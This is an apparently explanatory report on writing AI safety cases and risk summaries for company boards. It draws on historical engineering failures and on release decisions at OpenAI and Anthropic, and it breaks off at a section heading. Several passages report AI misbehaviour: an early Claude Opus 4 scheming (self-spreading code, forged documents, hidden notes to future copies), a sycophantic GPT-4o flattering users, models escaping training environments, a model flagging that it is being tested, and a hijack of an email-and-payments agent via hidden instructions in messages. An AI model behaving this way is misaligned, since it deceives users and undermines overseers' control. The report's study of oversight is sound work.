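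Suppose a company wants to give 200 security firms access to a model with strong cyber abilities for 90 days. Before testing starts, its board decides that the release must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a severe attack. Staff then write the following case. All the numbers in it are invented for this example.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that an attacker takes over a firm's account within 90 days is at most 10%. | Records of account thefts among existing business customers | The 200 firms use the same login system with stricter checks, so past thefts should overstate the danger. |
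| An attacker with an account has at most a 5% chance of getting decisive help before the company blocks it. | Sixty outside testers each tried until the company blocked them, and none succeeded. | Each tester had the skill and time of a likely attacker, and zero successes among 60 gives an upper bound of about 5%. |
| Decisive help has at most a 10% chance of causing a severe attack that would not have happened otherwise. | Specialists' estimates, based on past attacks | Most attacks fail for reasons that the model's help would not remove. |

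Each estimate assumes the previous step has happened, so staff can multiply them. The result is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which meets the board's standard.

Now suppose a reviewer discovers that the 60 results were single attempts, not the full efforts of 60 people, and that the monitoring system lets an attacker make five attempts before blocking the account. With a 5% chance of success each time, the attacker's overall chance rises to about 23%, and the risk to about 1 in 440. The company should now decide against releasing the model on those terms, even though the test results are the same, because the monitoring system allows repeated attempts.

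The specialists' estimate of 10% also deserves scrutiny, because no experiment supports it. If the true figure were above 20%, the release would fail the board's standard even if the rest of the case were right.

The case also has to state when it stops holding.

| Change | What happens to the case | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff train the model further. | The 60 testers attacked a different model. | Repeat the tests that the training could affect. |
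| The model gets new tools, such as the ability to run code on customers' systems. | Its help may lead to a severe attack more often. | Ask the specialists for new estimates. |
| The company expands access from 200 firms to 2,000. | The chance of an account theft rises from 10% to about 65%, and the overall risk to about 1 in 300. | Keep the limit until it has stronger account security. |
| Someone finds a better way of drawing out the model's abilities. | The 5% bound no longer applies. | Restrict access and test the new method. |

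Someone has to watch for each of these changes and have the authority to act. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that its Risk Reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. This condition does not specify which finding would reduce the company's confidence. A test score or a date would be easier for a director to follow up.

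### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research

METR's May 2026 review of another part of the same February report shows how a reasonable conclusion can rest on a poor argument. The threat was that AI models could automate research and development and greatly speed up technical progress. This could upset the balance of power between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the models had dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, which is the field Anthropic understands best and treats as an early indicator for others. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

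Anthropic's automated tests no longer provided much evidence that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. In another, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had chosen for ruling out a match with such a researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Some of the employees' experience was with earlier versions of the model. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met that threshold.

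Anthropic had already acknowledged in its system card for Opus 4.6 that five of the 16 participants at first answered differently. METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), disclosed that one of the five never directly gave the answer Anthropic counted. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its announcement, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR said an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

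If 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the negative answer, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who disagreed would be about 17%. With 15 employees, it would be about 18%. (The 3/*n* shortcut is less accurate for small samples and gives slightly higher figures.) The miscount therefore barely changes the bound, but a director who reads "none" has no reason to ask about dissent. Before the follow-up, five of the 16 employees (31%) had given an answer other than the negative one.

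Both bounds limit how many employees might think the model could replace a researcher, not the chance that it could. The employees could all be wrong, and METR doubted that they could judge this well, because its earlier experiments with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

A bigger problem was that the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if everyone chose it, the result could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

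The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned the threshold, its introduction described the survey as a main input for deciding whether the model had crossed that threshold, and a table described abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording, the small sample and the follow-up conversations minor issues. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

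Even a perfect survey would not have been enough, because the argument had two gaps. First, models could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. Second, Anthropic did not explicitly argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought that claim was probably correct but wanted evidence.

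METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful, but METR still needed the outside evidence. If it had only had the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion and might have classed some of its objections as critical.

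Months of successful public use do not show that executives had enough evidence when they approved the release in February. A board that treats METR's agreement as approval of the original argument might accept equally weak evidence for a more capable model.

Anthropic did not block METR's review or redact any of it. It explained that the respondents who had first answered differently had been considering an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. Because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, it dropped one significant and one minor issue when it updated its review. Anthropic's corrections would describe the survey more accurately, but they would not fix the answer options or the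 gaps in the argument.

By August, Anthropic was reporting a percentage score for how well its models could substitute for its researchers. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and a newer internal model 62.8%. A score can show progress that a yes-or-no question would miss, but Anthropic still has to decide what score counts as dangerous. METR had also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on AI research and gains in algorithmic efficiency.

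### Critics of AI safety cases

Some specialists in established safety engineering think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. They consider an aircraft engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

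The comparison is limited because engineers can calculate much of an engine's behaviour from its design, whereas AI developers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from how they trained it. Assessments of AI will therefore have to rely more on tests. But the objection still holds for training decisions. Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company had exposed models' written reasoning to considerable grading pressure during training, according to thezvi. Someone who tested only the finished model might not know to treat that reasoning with more caution.

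Feakins and colleagues also found a published AI safety case that gave evidence but no argument for its claim that a system posed "no risk of novel cyberattack". A low score on a hacking test would support that claim only if the test covered new kinds of attack and the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. An argument would have to include both assumptions, which a reviewer could then challenge.

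Another dispute is about how safety cases affect the people who write them. Greenblatt, a critic within AI safety research, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", making people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risks throughout development. But they share the worry about "paper safety", in which staff produce documents to confirm a decision already made, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft.

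Their reply describes a good safety case, but staff who have to argue that a model is ready for release will still tend to look for reasons to release it. Clymer and colleagues had earlier proposed that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but METR's review shows how much an outsider can find by looking for weaknesses in a developer's argument. A company could get much of the benefit by paying someone to write the best case against release and giving it to the board with the safety report.

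Ziosi and colleagues argue more broadly that new AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management or may even undermine it. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation during training would bring AI companies closer to established practice, though the first documents may fall well short of full safety cases.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the model keeps changing. At the start of a run, staff have to make claims about abilities the model does not yet have. They can choose a level of ability at which they will pause the run and rewrite the case. They also need evidence that the training environment is isolated and that someone would notice an escape. Anthropic's break-ins began in April, but the company did not start the review that uncovered them until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure,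 according to Rep. Casar's office. A claim that "staff would detect an escape" would have looked sound for about three months because nobody had searched the records.

Separate safety cases for training and release could split up stages that affect one another. Feakins and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier proposal for a "pretraining safety case". OpenAI could avoid the problem by making the release case start from the training case and list every assumption that has since failed. If a model had escaped its test environment during training, for example, the executives deciding on its release would see the incident, what staff changed afterwards, and any evidence that the change worked.

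## Writing the summary that executives and directors read

Few directors have time to read a full safety report, so many will decide based on its first page. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reviewed a government study of reactor accidents and found that its executive summary described the study poorly, though the public and policymakers had read it far more than any other part. Even a sound safety case can lead to a bad decision if its readers don't learn which step is weak.

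### What belongs on the first page

The page should open with the decision its readers have to make, such as whether to release a particular version of a model to all paying customers on Monday. A title like "Safety update" gives them nothing to approve or refuse. The recommendation comes next. US intelligence analysts have a similar rule in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, which tells them to put their main message up front. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.)

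The page then lists the realistic options, including a restricted release and a delay. If directors see only "release" and "withhold", they may approve a risky launch because the alternative looks extreme. Staff should give each option's cost and its residual risk for the same harm and period, much as the US medicines regulator sets out benefits and risks in a table.

Readers also need to know how confident staff are in these estimates, and why. An estimate of 1% based on thousands of realistic tests deserves more trust than the same estimate from a discussion among five specialists.

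The summary should include the strongest contrary evidence, even if the writers think they have an answer to it. They should choose one item, because a reader can easily miss the important limitation in a list of ten. If someone disagrees with the conclusions, the writers should give that person's name, or at least their role, rather than write "some concerns remain", so that directors know whom to question. What staff did not test should have its own line, because readers tend to assume that a report with many results covers everything important.

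Staff should also state what would reverse the recommendation. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR advised the company to specify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. ODNI asks analysts to identify indicators that would alter their judgments and to explain any change from earlier ones. A director who approved the last model because it lacked a particular capability needs to know whether the new model has it.

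One page cannot hold the argument behind each estimate, so each line should refer to the part of the full report that does.

### One release summarised twice

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that handles email and payments for business customers. Attackers could hijack it by hiding instructions in the messages it reads. The harm that worries the board is a large-scale theft, which the company defines as one affecting at least 1,000 customers. Staff could send the board this summary:

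> The agent is ready for general release. In automated testing it blocked 99.8% of 5,000 attacks, and 16 of 20 outside specialists could not take control of it. Monitoring performed well on the platforms that 70% of customers use. Staff estimate a 92% chance (range 80–97%) that no large-scale theft will occur in the first 90 days. Switching off payments would raise this to 99.5% (98–99.9%) but cost $4 million in revenue. A four-week delay for further training would raise it to 99% (96–99.7%) and cost $9 million. The product security team contributed to the review. The company's limit for this risk is 2%.

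They could also send this one, with the same test results and estimates:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the agent to all customers on Monday |
| Recommendation | Release it with payments switched off. |
| Risk with full release | 8% chance of a large-scale theft within 90 days (range 3–20%), against a company limit of 2% |
| Risk with payments off | 0.5% (0.1–2%), at a cost of $4 million in revenue |
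| Risk after a four-week delay | 1% (0.3–4%), at a cost of $9 million in revenue |
| Confidence | Moderate, because staff had to guess how many attackers would try |
| Strongest contrary evidence | 4 of 20 outside specialists took control of the agent, although it blocked 99.8% of 5,000 automated attacks. |
| Dissent | The head of product security would delay the release for four weeks. |
| Not tested | Monitoring in the phone app, which 30% of customers use |
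| What would reverse the recommendation | A specialist steals money with payments switched off, or the phone app's monitoring fails its test. |

Every number in the first summary is accurate, but a director can discover that a full release carries four times the permitted risk only by subtracting 92 from 100 and comparing the result with the limit in the last sentence. The writer reported the 16 attacks that failed instead of the four that succeeded, described the monitoring by what staff had tested, and presented an objection as a contribution. Pooling the two tests would have obscured the problem further, since the agent blocked 99.7% of all 5,020 attempts.

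After reading the second summary, the board could still reject the recommendation. Directors could side with the head of product security, or decide that a full release is worth the danger and publicly raise the limit, but they would know what they were choosing.

### What readers think "unlikely" means

Even a well-organised page can mislead if its readers attach different probabilities to the same words. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalled in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65%, while the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence gave him odds ranging from about 20% to 80%.

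Psychologists later studied the problem using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC assigns each of its probability terms a range, so "very likely" means more than 90%. David Budescu of Fordham University and his colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the reports containing these terms, according to Dialogue Earth. The volunteers tended to interpret the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations also varied widely, partly with their politics and their views on climate change.

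Budescu's group then ran a larger study, with 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same tendency. When the researchers put the numerical range next to the term, people's interpretations moved closer to the official definitions and they distinguished better between terms. In proposals to the IPCC (2016), Budescu recommended using both the term and the range, and narrowing the range where the evidence allows, for example "likely (65%–75%)" instead of a standard range of 60% to 85%.

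N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, saw no need for change. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had raised a serious objection. But Kent's colleagues had not objected to "serious possibility" either, because each thought its meaning was obvious.

A better reason for doubt is that Budescu studied the public, and experienced readers may agree more on what the terms mean. In a CIA survey, analysts and policy officials alike most often took "unlikely" to mean 20%, and about 80% of each group gave an answer close to that. They agreed much less about "next few years", with interpretations ranging from "two to three years" to "two to five years". Directors who join a board from another industry have not spent years reading the staff's reports, so they may interpret the terms more like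 Budescu's volunteers did.

ICD 203 gives US analysts two sets of terms with fixed ranges:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

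A critic in The Cipher Brief calls this scale restrictive and cumbersome, and doubts that analysts use it often, since much of their best work happens in quick emails and phone calls. That objection is fair for a phone call, but people writing a safety report have time to choose a number.

A more serious limitation for AI is that the scale's lowest band is 1–5%, whereas a board might refuse a release over a 1 in 500 chance of killing thousands of people. Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as "very low but not negligible". A director who equated "very low" with "very unlikely" in ICD 203 would take it to mean 5–20%, while another might take it to mean one in a million. In its review of Anthropic's report, METR called the risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment of internal use. When Anthropic raised its own rating from "very low"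 to "low" in August 2026, directors who had only the words could not tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

A clearer statement than "very low" would be "We estimate a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 that this model contributes to a catastrophe in the next six months" (the numbers are invented). Staff may say they cannot estimate the risk this precisely. If they cannot choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the board should know that, and "very low" would hide it.

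Confidence is different from probability, and ICD 203 prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But the two are related. A research note from the National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical for an analyst to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgment, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

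The same applies to very small risks. Suppose staff estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 but see a 10% chance that their argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times their estimate. Few directors will do that calculation themselves if the first page gives only "1 in 10,000, moderate confidence".

### The reactor study that compared accidents with meteors

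Numbers can mislead too. In 1972, the US government asked a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the danger from accidents at nuclear power plants. About 60 people and various consultants worked for three years on what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The full study was nearly a foot thick.

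The team knew that many of the deaths from a serious accident would occur years later because of radiation. It was the first to systematically calculate delayed cancers, genetic defects and land contamination. It also found that small leaks, operator errors and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down contributed substantially to the overall risk.

The executive summary described the risks as "comparatively small" on its first page. It stated that other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. Its charts compared 100 reactors with plane crashes, fires, earthquakes and meteors. Only a footnote explained that the charts counted just the nuclear deaths expected soon after an accident. The stated reason was that comparable figures for delayed deaths from other accidents were not available.

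A table on page 10 of the summary listed the delayed cancers. An accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year at first, and could easily cause more than 1,000 in total, mostly over a few decades. With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident would be about 1 in 10,000. A page earlier, the summary put the chance of 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in a million, the same as for a meteor striking an American population centre and killing 1,000 people. A reader who counted the cancers would have thought a disaster on that scale about 100 times more likely than the comparison suggested.

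Several reviewers of the draft had asked the team to label the charts "early fatalities", but the team did not. Lewis and colleagues called this an egregious case of ignoring valid criticism. They thought the summary had a "soothing tone" and was aimed at the public instead of decision-makers. They could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it understated the uncertainty.

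EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, disputed part of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's numbers were probably pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by less than a factor of four. Even if EPRI was right, the summary left the delayed deaths out of its main charts.

The study reassured the NRC's leaders. In a 1975 press release, they called it a "soundly based and impressive work" and repeated the favourable comparisons. In January 1979, the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the executive summary. The NRC no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable, and told staff to distribute the study only with a copy of the Lewis committee's report.

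Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the study's methods sound and wanted the NRC to use them more widely. They complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the study's findings on small leaks, shutdowns and human error. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. A better summary might not have prevented the accident, but a regulator would have found a list of the most dangerous weaknesses more useful than a comparison with meteors.

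### The charts on the eve of the Challenger launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew that hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights and that cold rubber takes longer to seal a joint. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had caused some of the worst damage. The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was about 31°F (−1°C).

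The engineers had a few hours to prepare 13 charts for a teleconference with NASA that evening. They recommended not launching below 53°F, but their list of past O-ring damage did not include temperatures, and another chart gave temperatures for only two earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Gas had leaked past O-rings on both flights, so NASA managers could reply that leaks happened in warm weather too.

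Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, showed what the discussion had missed. Participants had judged the effect of temperature from the seven flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear trend. Adding the 16 flights without damage reveals one:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 0 |
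| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

Dalal and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure changed with temperature. They estimated that it was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to about 2%. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, but that uncertainty was also a reason to wait. A reader doesn't need statistics to understand the simple table.

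NASA managers sharply challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers, and sent NASA a new recommendation to launch. It described the temperature data as "not conclusive". The senior officials who gave final approval never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

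The people at the teleconference had no agreed estimate of the danger to put on a chart. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reports that NASA had long resisted calculating such probabilities, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, later complained in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had rethought its approach enough.

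### The slides about Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. NASA already knew that damage to the shuttle's heat protection could be fatal. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a researcher recounts that she began studying the risk from the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles in 1988, after the head of mission safety and some astronauts told her they were worried about it.

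While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers from NASA and its contractors tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Their computer model predicted that the foam could have gone through the tiles. They discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage, but the model's data came from much smaller pieces of debris. Without photographs of the wing, they did not know exactly where the foam had hit.

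One of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" meant that the model erred on the side of caution, so a manager who read only the title would have been reassured. The most important fact was at the bottom, in the smallest type. The foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, while the debris in the tests had a volume of 3 cubic inches. The slide did not mention that this made the foam 640 times larger than anything the test data covered. The information designer Edward Tufte pointed out that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times for very different things, including this 640-fold gap and damage that could destroy the shuttle.

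The mission managers heard a short oral summary and concluded that the foam did not threaten the crew's safety. They had already declined to pursue the engineers' requests for photographs. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. The slide was about tiles, but investigators found that the foam had probably made a hole in the carbon panels along the wing's front edge.

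### Pressure from above

Many people who have studied the two shuttle accidents doubt that better charts would have prevented them. Thiokol's engineers had plainly recommended against launching Challenger. Their managers reversed the advice after NASA, an important customer, objected to it. The engineers felt they had to prove that a launch would be unsafe, when NASA normally demanded proof that it was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to see O-ring damage as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely. On Columbia, engineers asked for photographs that would have shown whether the foam had damaged the shuttle. The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to it as much as the foam had.

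This evidence is strong, and organisational pressure was probably the main cause of both decisions. But pressure also affects what people write. Engineers who expect an argument may soften a title or put an awkward number at the bottom of a slide, and managers may omit an objection when they pass a recommendation upward. If an entry for dissent had been required, NASA managers would still have challenged Thiokol, but the officials above them could have learned that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

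The entry will only work if the manager who wants the release does not control it. Dissenters should write their own line. The staff who ran the tests should confirm the final version of the page, because anyone who shortens a report may remove a qualification without knowing why it was there. The board's secretary could return any page with a blank entry. Executives under pressure may still approve the release, but directors will have the warning in writing, and their duty of oversight under Delaware law gives them a reason to ask about it before they agree.

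## What AI companies did with safety reports

Investigators of the two shuttle accidents could read the engineers' slides and question the people who made them. AI companies rarely publish the internal documents behind a release decision, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose, what employees tell journalists, and what witnesses say in court. These sources describe a handful of decisions since 2022 in some detail. In the earliest of these decisions, the people who were supposed to review the model had no opportunity to do so.

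### GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had heard about the missing approval from others, described the episode to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had, and that the board had not approved it beforehand. The confirmation is good evidence because Microsoft had an interest in maintaining its denial.

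According to Keach Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*, OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it in the meeting. That winter, Hagey reports, Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

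This part of the account is less certain than the test itself, because it relies on participants' memories and OpenAI has not published the minutes. If it is accurate, directors who wanted to know whether the safety board was doing its job had to ask for the paperwork, because they could not rely on what executives told them in meetings.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board of directors fired Altman, and the facts about the model's safety review are in dispute. In Hagey's account, Altman had told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think the model needed to go to the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. Altman may have lied, or he may have misunderstood a lawyer. A written waiver, signed by the lawyer and copied to the safety board, would have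 prevented either a lie or a misunderstanding.

### What the jury heard and what it decided

The dispute came up again in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused them of betraying its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about a stronger version of the GPT-4 Turbo story, in which Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe.

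Schizer is right about the principle, since a chief executive who skips reviews will eventually skip one that matters. But he was assuming that Molo's version of events would be proved, so his testimony is not evidence that those events happened. He was an expert witness for Musk's side, paid $1,500 an hour, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Natasha McCauley, an OpenAI director from 2018 until Altman's return in November 2023, said in a recorded deposition that the company's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. She accused Altman of lying and resisting oversight, and said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

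Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He said he felt bad about "misunderstandings" and acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

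The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's board had hired, concluded in 2024 that the previous board fired Sam Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. This counts against the idea that a particular dangerous release led to the firing, but it does not settle whether directors received accurate information about safety reviews. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation.

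On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, the court did not rule on whether Altman had misled the board. Musk said he would appeal.

### Why OpenAI overruled its testers on GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning from its own testers. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

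OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

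OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It relied on the numbers because users liked the update, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The problem was obvious by 27 April, and the next day the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B results were worse evidence than they looked, because people tend to like flattery. As an invented example, suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and that sycophantic updates pass a popularity test 90% of the time while sound ones pass 70% of the time. Passing the test then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%. The A/B results could show that users would like the update, but they were not a reason to dismiss the testers' concerns. A safety report could have included this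 point in one sentence.

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reported a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had found the update too eager to validate users. Employees told the journalists that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

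If OpenAI is right, the testers sensed a problem but did not identify it, and a dedicated test would have helped most. If the employees are right, people at the company had identified it before the release, and whoever decided to release the model either did not hear about it or overruled them. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so outsiders cannot tell whether the objection reached anyone senior. The safety advisory group may have had no role, because the Preparedness Framework does not track sycophancy.

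OpenAI changed its rules afterwards. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B results look good. That gives testers a better chance of being heard, but someone still has to decide how much unease is enough to block a release.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave Anthropic a much blunter warning in 2025, advising it not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company. Apollo had tested the model for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer does not share, and advised against release because the model deceived so often when deception was useful. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed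 in practice. Anthropic published the findings in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025).

Anthropic did not release that version to the public. Its staff had noticed similar problems, including a tendency to obey harmful instructions, which they traced partly to training data left out by accident. Anthropic retrained the model and released it in May 2025.

The evidence does not show that Apollo stopped a dangerous release. Developers routinely test early versions they never intend to sell, and Anthropic might have fixed the problem without outside advice. Apollo's findings did give the company a second opinion, based on different tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a recommendation that many companies would have left out. However, the card gave Apollo's findings only for the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests for the version customers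 received. Anthropic's policy at the time gave decisions about required safeguards to the chief executive and a designated officer, but it is not clear who considered Apollo's advice.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 without a formal assessment from Apollo. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests. However, the model's output mentioned so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without lengthy new experiments, so it gave no formal assessment.

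Executives can easily misread such an outcome. Apollo had neither cleared the model nor objected to it. A first page that listed only objections would have had a blank where Apollo's warning about Opus 4 had been, even though Apollo was now less able to judge. "Apollo could not reach a conclusion" belongs in the entry for what staff did not test.

### Two delays at OpenAI

The clearest evidence that directors have delayed a release is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 that OpenAI's board committee had formally requested two delays. He was under oath and had taken part in the decisions, but he was also a defence witness describing the work of a committee he chairs. He told the jury it had not been his experience that OpenAI "prioritized profit over safety". That opinion is weaker evidence than his account of the two delays, because they are specific events and other people at OpenAI could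 contradict him about them.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what in the safety reports troubled it. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so if he took part in both requests, the committee made them between then and his testimony. The requests cannot have been about GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, which came later.

It is also unclear how many releases the committee reviewed in that time. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in fifty could mean that staff fixed most problems beforehand or that the committee rarely heard about them. Not For Private Gain described the testimony as encouraging but called for OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its authority.

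### Restricting Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

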